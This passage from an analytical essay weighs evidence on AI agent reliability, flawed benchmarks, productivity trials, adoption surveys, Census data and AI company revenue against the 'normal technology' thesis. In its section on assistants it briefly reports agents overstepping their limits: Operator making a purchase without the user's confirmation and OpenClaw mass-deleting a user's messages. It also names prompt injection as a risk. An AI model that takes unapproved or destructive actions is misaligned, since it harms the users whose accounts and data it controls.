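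The formula also assumes that every step carries the same risk, independently of the others. The technology company TinyFish objects on its blog that nobody has measured a single per-step success rate that could be raised to a power. The same per-step average can produce very different completion rates. An agent that gets every step right in 95% of tasks, and every step wrong in the other 5%, averages 95% per step but completes 95% of its 20-step tasks, not the 36% the formula predicts.

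### Faulty tests and messier ones

Some failures on agent benchmarks come from errors in the benchmark. An earlier check of τ-bench had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the marking key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When they compared the two sets, every agent was noticeably more accurate on the clean tasks. Agents also looked better calibrated, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong appears overconfident. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so the benchmark's errors don't explain those weaknesses.

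OpenAI found faults in the best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in existing software. Its February 2026 audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That share can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked at the problems where faults were most likely. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so the net error is hard to estimate. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

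Narayanan and Kapoor want to add tests that look more like real work. In April 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on "long, messy tasks". In its first test, agents had to build a phone app and upload it to Apple's App Store. Coding benchmarks usually leave out the step of getting a finished product into another company's system. A single test can show that an agent is able to complete a task, but measuring how often it succeeds would take many repetitions, and long tasks are expensive to repeat.

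Company demonstrations have the same weakness, and the company also chooses what to show. In May 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built an entire operating system from one prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues warned against concluding that AI can now build complex software cheaply, and argued for independent evaluation.

### What AI adds to people's work

Controlled trials measure whether people get more done with AI than without it, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which was run for METR. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided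 whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut that time by 20%. It had actually made them 19% slower. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

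Earlier experiments found that AI sped programmers up by 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. METR's setting was much less favourable to AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, the programmers already knew them well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or later models. The gap between the programmers' beliefs and their actual speed is the more lasting result, because so much of the evidence for AI's usefulness comes from people saying that it helps them.

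METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

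Both later intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the programmers who benefited most were the least willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some programmers worked on something else while their agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

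Surveys give much larger numbers. When METR (2026) asked people that spring how AI had changed their work, the median answers were that it made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, and value isn't speed, but the comparison is a reason to distrust the larger figures. METR's staff, who know about the gap between estimated and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

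AI had therefore probably made programmers faster by early 2026, but nobody has measured the gain well. This is compatible with the low reliability scores, because a programmer can catch an agent's mistakes before they do any damage. We can infer little from the trials about agents working alone.

There is less evidence from outside software. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the whole series. Studies of other work have tended to find that AI helps less experienced people most, but this trial suggests that the pattern may not hold for work done by hand.

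### Whether any assistant passed Narayanan's test

To pass, an assistant has to appear by the end of 2026, work out of the box, and handle emails and flight bookings well enough that Narayanan would want to use it.

No assistant came close to being dependable enough to use in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. He is a sceptic and chose a striking example, but other failures were more expensive. Rabanser and colleagues cite one in which Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, bought something without the user's confirmation.

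The strongest candidate for a dependable agent is OpenClaw, an assistant that became popular in early 2026. It acts on its own initiative, using what it knows about its owner's life. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on its "remarkable" testimonials, which include people who claim to run entire companies through it. The same article reports that OpenClaw suddenly began mass-deleting the messages of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. If someone with her job can't control the assistant, most users can't be expected to.

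OpenClaw is general enough for Cotra's test, and many people wanted to use it, but it fails the requirement to work out of the box. According to *Agents Unleashed*, it launched with many security flaws, and many users put it on a separate computer to protect their private data. In *OpenClaw*, published in Scientific American, Béchard (2026) advises readers to treat the agent like a new employee, with minimal permissions and close supervision. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, told Fortune (2026) that users could give it more authority than they realised.

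Better engineering can fix individual flaws, but the more access an assistant has to someone's calendar, email and files, the more useful it becomes and the more damage it can do. The consultancy Thoughtworks, which rates OpenClaw "Caution", identifies this problem, which also affects assistants from established companies. Narayanan's list of barriers included both missing context and prompt injection. OpenClaw gets more context by reading its owner's messages and files, but this also gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Keeping it on a separate computer, away from the owner's real email, is safer, but then it is no longer the assistant that Cotra described.

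Travel companies hadn't solved the problem by the summer of 2026 either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking Holdings, still described a travel agent "in the pocket" as a goal. The agent would rebook a disrupted trip after a single "yes". Fogel has a commercial incentive to claim that such a product already exists, which makes his description of it as a goal more credible.

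No assistant had passed the test by mid-2026, and Narayanan still described reliability as an unsolved barrier in his keynote that July. Models released since then could still pass by the end of the year. Testimonials won't settle whether one does, because the programmers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed. A fair trial would give the assistant, with its default settings, to a few hundred ordinary people, who would connect their real email and payment cards for a month. Independent researchers would count the wrong bookings, the messages users didn't want sent and the people who switched it off.

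## How fast people and firms took up AI

Hundreds of millions of people now use AI assistants, even though the answers need checking. The two camps disagree about how quickly this happened, mostly because they count different things. Some figures count everyone who has access to AI, and others count anyone who uses it, even for one question a month. Still others measure how many hours people work with AI, or how much of their work involves it. For American workers, the highest of these figures is more than ten times the lowest.

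| Measure | Share | Date | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 | Executives |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Workers |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Spring 2026 | Workers |
| Workers who use AI at work every day | 13% | February 2026 | Workers |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | Spring 2026 | Workers |

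Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on access to AI at work. The daily figure comes from a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The other three come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the survey's results in the FRED database, for example in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

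### Access and the first 100 million users

Narayanan and Kapoor think people who talk about rapid adoption often mistake deployment for diffusion. Their main example is a widely shared chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix did.

They think the comparison is unfair. The three social networks were of little use until other people joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. The chart also covers only two months, which is long enough for curious people to try a widely discussed product but not to change how they work. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, grew at least as fast at first and then disappointed.

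These are good reasons to ignore the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that growth slowed sharply after those two months, because ChatGPT had apparently only doubled from 100 million users to 200 million over the next year. OpenAI's announcements of weekly users show that growth soon picked up again.

| Announced | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
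| February 2025 | 400 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |

OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users doubled in nine months and then quadrupled in the next fourteen. It had reached 700 million by the time Narayanan and Kapoor published their criticism in September 2025. They may also have mixed two measures, since the 100 million in the chart was an outside estimate of monthly users, and weekly counts are normally lower. OpenAI's figures are unaudited and count anyone who sends at least one message a week. Even if they are accurate, they help little in deciding between the two views, because both sides expect a free product to reach many people quickly.

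The number of people who use a particular capability is more informative. Few ChatGPT users chose the "thinking" models at first. GPT-5 came with a switcher that picks a thinking model automatically when a question seems to need one. Within days, according to Sam Altman, the share using a thinking model each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

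Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a success for OpenAI's shift from building models to building products, and it fits their second stage. But it also weakens their use of the 1% as evidence that people are slow to take up a capability they already have, because one change to a menu raised that share about sevenfold without anyone having to learn anything. Some of what looks like slow human adjustment is bad product design, which a company can fix in a week. Still, 93% of free users did not use a thinking model on a given day, even when the software chose the model for them.

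### Generative AI against the PC and the internet

The best comparison with earlier technologies comes from Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin, the economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey, and their co-author David Deming. They measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that generative AI had spread faster overall than either the personal computer or the internet, but only as fast as the PC at work.

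Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after its introduction, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. PC use had reached 20% after three years. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* now puts generative AI use at 45% in August 2024 and 62% in May 2026. Use at work rose from 33% to 45% over the same period.

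So if adoption means any use, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to "completely disagree" that people are adopting AI unprecedentedly fast. But generative AI had a large advantage over the PC. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s the price of a PC put people off for years, and those who bought one found a slow, expensive internet with few websites. ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a computer and internet access. Yet in 2024 it had not spread much faster at work than the PC had, even though employers didn't have to buy machines for it. This suggests that the price of equipment was not the main reason offices were slow to adopt the PC. It favours the normal-technology thesis, which attributes the delay to learning and reorganisation.

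The figures are self-reported, and the survey recruits from an online panel whose members are paid a small amount to answer questions and might be unusually comfortable with new software. But its estimates of ChatGPT use closely match those from a survey that recruits people by postal address and includes people without internet access. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) avoids self-reports by tracking what households browse on home computers, and finds similarly rapid growth. Gallup's figure for use at work rose from 21% in 2023 to 50% in February 2026. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that a survey by Hartley and colleagues recently found a fall in use at work.

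### How much of the work

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a US government database. The workers ticked the tasks they performed, then the ones for which they regularly used AI. Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks have a rate above 50%.

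AI use ranges from 87% among computer and information research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers, according to a summary by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026). Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, far below the 61% predicted from the content of their work, perhaps because they handle sensitive records. Figures for individual occupations are uncertain because the sample is spread across hundreds of them. The finding that almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, for example, should be checked with a second survey before anyone relies on it.

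Differences in AI use within occupations are more informative than the ranking of occupations. People who do the same task have access to the same models, so model capability can't explain why one uses AI and another doesn't. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference either. Experience seems to matter more, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-off effort to learn the tool for an obvious purpose and then apply it elsewhere, in which case use will keep deepening. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk published by How to Think About Technology (2026), the speaker describes the same process from the standpoint of technology studies and calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". In this account, early adopters show others what is possible, hype encourages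 people to experiment, and most people wait until the benefits are obvious.

Hours of use are the hardest part of adoption to measure and matter most for the economy. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, relied on an early estimate of 0.5% to 3.5%. That estimate now looks too low, but their point that the share was small still holds.

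Most of the growth came from new users. Over the same period, the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If those people account for nearly all the assisted hours and work a 40-hour week, the average user's time with AI rose from about 5.8 hours a week to about 6.4. That is an increase of about 10% in almost two years, while the models became much more capable. Bick and Blandin also ask people how much time AI saves them, but the answers deserve little trust, because programmers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

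Measured growth in daily use depends on the starting month. Allen reports that 12% of workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, up 2.9 points in a year. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published that month, reports almost no change over a year, from 12.1% to 12.6%. The figures probably differ because use at work dipped in late 2024, so growth looks much stronger when measured from the dip than from just before it.

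AI was involved in 6% of working hours after three and a half years, as the thesis would lead us to expect. But *AI 2027* also describes an ordinary economy in 2026, so this figure should move a reader only slightly towards the thesis. Slow growth in hours per user counts a little more against the opposing view, because people did not rely on AI much more as the models improved.

### Two Census questions

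The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023. Every two weeks it receives about 20,000 answers from a sample that closely matches the US mix of large and small firms. Until autumn 2025 it asked, about the previous two weeks, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to a little under 10% in September 2025, and 3.9 percentage points of that rise came in the final year.

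In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function" instead, and the share answering yes jumped from under 10% to about 18%. A bakery whose owner writes advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully have said no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series would therefore make a change of wording look like a surge in adoption. At the pace of the old series' final year, that rise would have taken about fifteen months, but the joined chart would show it in about three.

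Multiplying the old figures by a fixed number doesn't correct for the break either, because the change affected industries differently. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, which makes sense if manufacturers mostly used AI in the office and rarely on the production line. Weighting firms by their number of employees widens the gap between the old and new figures. Mint's article put the weighted share at 11% under the old wording, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts it at 32% under the new one. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old question was flawed all along, because 46.6% of businesses in Ramp's payments data pay for AI, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms.

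Counting only answers to the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The share reached 21.7% in July, according to an analysis by the office-rental company WeWork that appears in Poets&Quants' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Up to May, the growth came from firms with at least 20 employees, and use in smaller firms didn't change significantly. Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer functions, such as sales or marketing.

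These figures are much lower than the 78% in the table above, partly because the executives' survey weights firms by employment. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If all of them and no other firms used AI, the share would be 0.9% by firms and 56% by employees. A large gap remains between 32% and 78%. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, while firms answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial uses. The executives themselves averaged about an hour and a half of AI use per week across four countries, and 28% used none, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same research.

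Surveys of enthusiasts give even higher figures. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents used AI in a survey of people who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses. The Census Bureau's figure for firms with four or fewer employees is under 20%. Since respectable surveys can be found to support either fast or slow adoption, a prediction about firms is useless unless it specifies the survey question as well as the percentage.

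### Projecting the Census figures

A new technology's share of users often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, steepest at the halfway point and slow again at the end. The simplest such curve is the logistic,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where p is the share of firms using AI, m is the date when it reaches one half and k sets the speed. On this curve, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by the same proportion every year. The new Census series gives two points to fit, about 18% at its start in late 2025 and about 22% eight months later. The odds went from 0.22 to 0.28, which is growth of about 46% a year. A share of 50% means odds of 1, and at that pace it arrives after another 3.4 years, around the end of 2029. A share of 90% means odds of 9 and takes 9.2 years, until autumn 2035.

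Small changes to the two points move these dates a long way.

| Assumption | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22% in eight months | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| 17.7% to 21.7% in six months, as in WeWork's analysis | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| True figures were 18.5% and 21.5% | 4.6 | 12.4 |
| True figures were 17.5% and 22.5% | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| Only 60% of firms ever use AI | 4.8 | Never |

An error of half a point at each end is plausible. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the standard errors of the Census figures for single sectors at one to three points. The national figure is more precise but still varies from one survey to the next. A ceiling below 100% is also plausible, because 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and some of them may never have a use for AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025)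 avoids fitting a curve to a few months of data by basing its timeline on the spread of comparable earlier technologies. This assumes that AI will spread as they did, which is the point in dispute.

Over short periods, firms have slightly overestimated their own adoption of AI. When the new series began, firms' plans implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, but the share was 19.8% in early May and reached about 22% only in July. Over longer periods, executives expect much less growth than the curve projects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some in the next three years, whereas the curve projects growth of 25 percentage points in that time. Most firms in that survey say they already use AI, so fewer are left to start, but the executives still don't expect rapid adoption.

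The curve also leaves out anything that would change its speed, such as much better models, a recession or new laws. *AI 2027* predicts such a change. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor that effects may well arrive gradually at first without AI being normal. A logistic curve fitted in 2026 can't answer that objection, but it shows what a departure from the current trend would look like. For half of firms to use AI by the end of 2027, the odds that a firm uses AI would have to grow more than twice as fast as they have so far. That would be much easier to explain on the superintelligence view than on the thesis.

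Even adoption at the projected pace wouldn't amount to the transformation that the thesis says will take decades. The curve projects that about three quarters of American firms will be using AI for something by the end of 2032, ten years after ChatGPT's release. A firm counts if it has used AI once in the past two weeks, which it can do without reorganising any of its work.

### How this compares with earlier technologies

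The usual yardstick for slow diffusion is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. But this lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, and most of the world reached that point with AI within months of ChatGPT's release. Comin's later work with Martí Mestieri is more relevant to the present dispute because it also covers how intensively countries used each technology. Comin and Mestieri found that the lags between rich and poor countries had shrunk over two centuries, while the gap in intensity of use had grown.

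Industrial robots show how slowly a technology can spread. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) cites a finding that only 45% of American manufacturing workers were exposed to robotics in 2016–18, 50 years after the first major advances.

Electric motors are the closest parallel because historians measured their share of factory power, which is more like a share of working hours than a count of users. That share rose from about 5% around 1900 to 78% in 1929, so its odds grew by about 16% a year. The odds for AI's share of working hours have grown by about 30% a year since 2024. On the curve's logarithmic scale, AI is spreading through work nearly twice as fast as electricity spread through factories. If its growth continued at that rate, AI would be involved in half of all working hours in about 2036.

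Less than two years of self-reported hours can't support a precise date, and AI may never be useful in half of all working hours. Still, the estimated pace is faster than in the history Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to, and much too slow for AI to have transformed the world by 2030.

### What AI companies earn

Revenue is the strongest evidence for fast adoption, because people seldom keep paying for something they don't use. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In September 2026, Axios put the figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. A month earlier, Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. All these figures are unaudited run rates, which companies calculate by scaling recent revenue,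 often one month's, up to a year. While revenue is growing, a run rate is higher than what the company earned over the past year.

If the reports are roughly right, OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in about nine months, while the share of Americans using generative AI at work rose by a few percentage points, so existing customers must be spending much more. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the investment in AI, and Narayanan told Persuasion that adoption has been fastest among software engineers.

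The hours figures miss work that agents do unattended. If a programmer starts several agents and goes to lunch, the survey counts one user and can't count more hours than the programmer worked. Of the adoption data, only revenue reflects the agents' work. Surveys of people's hours measured diffusion fairly well while AI mostly answered questions, but they will miss more of it each year if agents do more of the work unattended.

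Revenue is also a distorted measure of adoption. Companies like Cursor, which sells a code editor, pay AI companies for models and charge their own customers, so adding up the industry's revenue counts some use twice. Some buyers are start-ups spending investors' money, and others are firms running trials they may abandon. Mint estimated the industry's revenue at about $50 billion a year in late 2025, against roughly $650 billion a year needed to justify its planned investment. The reported run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic alone now add up to about $135 billion. That is a large rise in under a year, but it is about a fifth of the $650 billion and roughly 0.1% of world output.

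Revenue supports the superintelligence view more than any other adoption measure does. Alexander argued that the most aggressive adopters would set the pace, and rapidly growing spending by a minority of customers is what we would expect if he were right. Fast growth for a while is also consistent with the thesis, because software is the field where an AI's mistakes are easiest to find and undo. The two explanations predict different results when the same growth has to come from customers such as hospitals, insurers and builders, where checking is harder and mistakes do more harm.

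## Whether organisations have rebuilt their work around AI

Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote that adaptation, the last stage the thesis describes, "has not really started yet", even in software engineering. Software is the best place to check his claim because AI agents spread there first and few regulations limit their use, so if AI hasn't reorganised programming, it probably hasn't reorganised much else.

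### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor describe knowledge work as a three-layer "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They apply the idea to programmers in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026). Deciding means working out what customers need and how to build it. Executing means writing and debugging the code. Delivering means testing the software, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026), discussing the essay on his blog, notes that deciding and delivering also depend on a deep understanding of the code and the business.

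Narayanan told Persuasion that each layer is about a third of the work. Suppose a project takes 30 weeks, ten for each layer. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes one week and the whole project takes 21 weeks, or 30% less time.

| What AI does | Length of project | Time saved | Projects per year, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes coding ten times faster | 21 weeks | 30% | 1.43 times |
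| Makes coding instant | 20 weeks | 33% | 1.5 times |
| Makes coding ten times faster, but the other layers take 25% longer | 26 weeks | 13% | 1.15 times |
| Makes coding ten times faster and the other layers twice as fast | 11 weeks | 63% | 2.7 times |

Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves almost no time, and further gains have to come mostly from the other two layers. Narayanan says work in those layers has expanded to fill the time that AI saved. That could be bad, if AI's code takes longer to check, or good, if teams are using the time to build better software.

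The thirds are a rough estimate, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If coding were half the work, making it ten times faster would save 45% of the time, and making it instant would still only double output. The argument depends much more on the claim that the outer layers resist automation "in a way that will not be overcome by capability improvements alone". This is plausible for accountability, since a customer wants somebody to blame however good the model is. It is less obvious for testing, another part of delivery, which software can already partly do.

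### From written code to used software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from faster coding reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They matched each with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as the programmer types), agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work unattended.

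| Output | With all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If one step's output grows by a factor A while human effort at the next step stays the same, the next step's output grows by

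G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily a step depends on the one before it, and σ measures how easily extra output from the earlier step can replace human effort. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3, best fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete raised lines of code by a factor of 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts that files changed will rise by a factor of 1.54 and releases by a factor of 1.09. The measured factors were 1.51 and 1.10.

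With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise files changed by only 59% and releases by about 9%. But agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20%. If the model is right, the agents must already be helping with the later steps as well as writing code. This is at most suggestive evidence against the claim that the outer layers resist automation, since Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and chose two parameters to fit five numbers.

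People don't seem to be using the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps attracted no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The numbers of new Android apps and Chrome extensions also rose, but their total downloads did not. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or whether good ones are going unnoticed because people have limited attention for new apps.

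Nobody assigned the tools at random, and developers may adopt them just as they start a busy period. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23% in commits. The rise for agents that work alongside programmers was 109%, so timing can't explain most of the effect on coding. Timing could matter more for releases, where the effect is small. The rise in releases came almost entirely from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and was close to zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent.

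The study covers only public code, so it misses the software that companies write for themselves and much of what they sell to each other. It also ends in early 2026, before the strongest current models came out. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between coding and releases may narrow as AI reaches later steps of development.

### The company that ordered a doubling

Some companies now order their staff to use AI. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who wouldn't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed company that sells customer-support software and doesn't limit what its engineers spend on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

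He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months. Part of that rise would probably have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, they compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the output of other developers at the company in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, with a jump of about 12% on adoption and a larger gain that built up with use. Two stricter methods gave much smaller average gains of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain was not statistically significant.

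When a manager turns a number into a target, people often find ways to raise it without doing more work. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines instead of shrinking, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But they couldn't tell what the additional code was worth to the company or its customers. The code also became more expensive to produce, because monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

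The company changed how it checked code to keep up with the growing number of pull requests. These tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. This is a real reorganisation, and most of it took less than a year. It shows that a company can hand part of the delivery layer to AI if it accepts less checking by people. The arithmetic of thirds does not allow output to double when only coding gets faster.

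It is harder to say whether this was wise. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures cover days or weeks, and neglected code can take years to become a problem. AI-written code also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

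He and colleagues treat the company as an upper bound on what an average firm could expect, because it was enthusiastic, spent freely and had many new projects. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Most large organisations depend on old software, so their transition may be much slower.

The two studies explain the growth in gains over time differently, which matters for the thesis. He and colleagues suggest that programmers have to learn how to use AI. If so, every new profession will need its own period of learning. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better models, because early users of Claude Code gained much more after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If they are right, a company can get part of the gain by waiting for the next release. He and colleagues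 tried to separate the two causes but couldn't, because an imaginary model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect in their calculation as the real ones.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The strongest case against slow change in software is the rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude for much of the rewrite. He has an interest in making it sound impressive, but he discloses this at the start, and outsiders can check the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside the Claude program on his computer and found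 the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner set up four groups of 16 Claude agents, which wrote the new code in about two days. Each commit went through two reviews before the agents saved it. When the agents finished, none of the code would compile into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

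Translating a program suits AI because the old version settles any question about what the new one should do. Nobody had to ask customers what they wanted from the new Bun. The result was also unusually easy to check. Rust's compiler catches many mistakes by itself and is especially strict about how programs use memory, and the two versions should behave identically. In the keynote, Narayanan said that AI is still much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and a port is close to an ideal example.

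Sumner also had the understanding that the outer layers require. He had worked on Bun since April 2021, and Bun began as a line-by-line translation of part of another program, so he knew both the code and this kind of work. An engineer new to the half a million lines of code would have found it much harder to judge the agents' work. Sumner also didn't have to persuade a cautious customer, because his employer owned Bun and makes the model.

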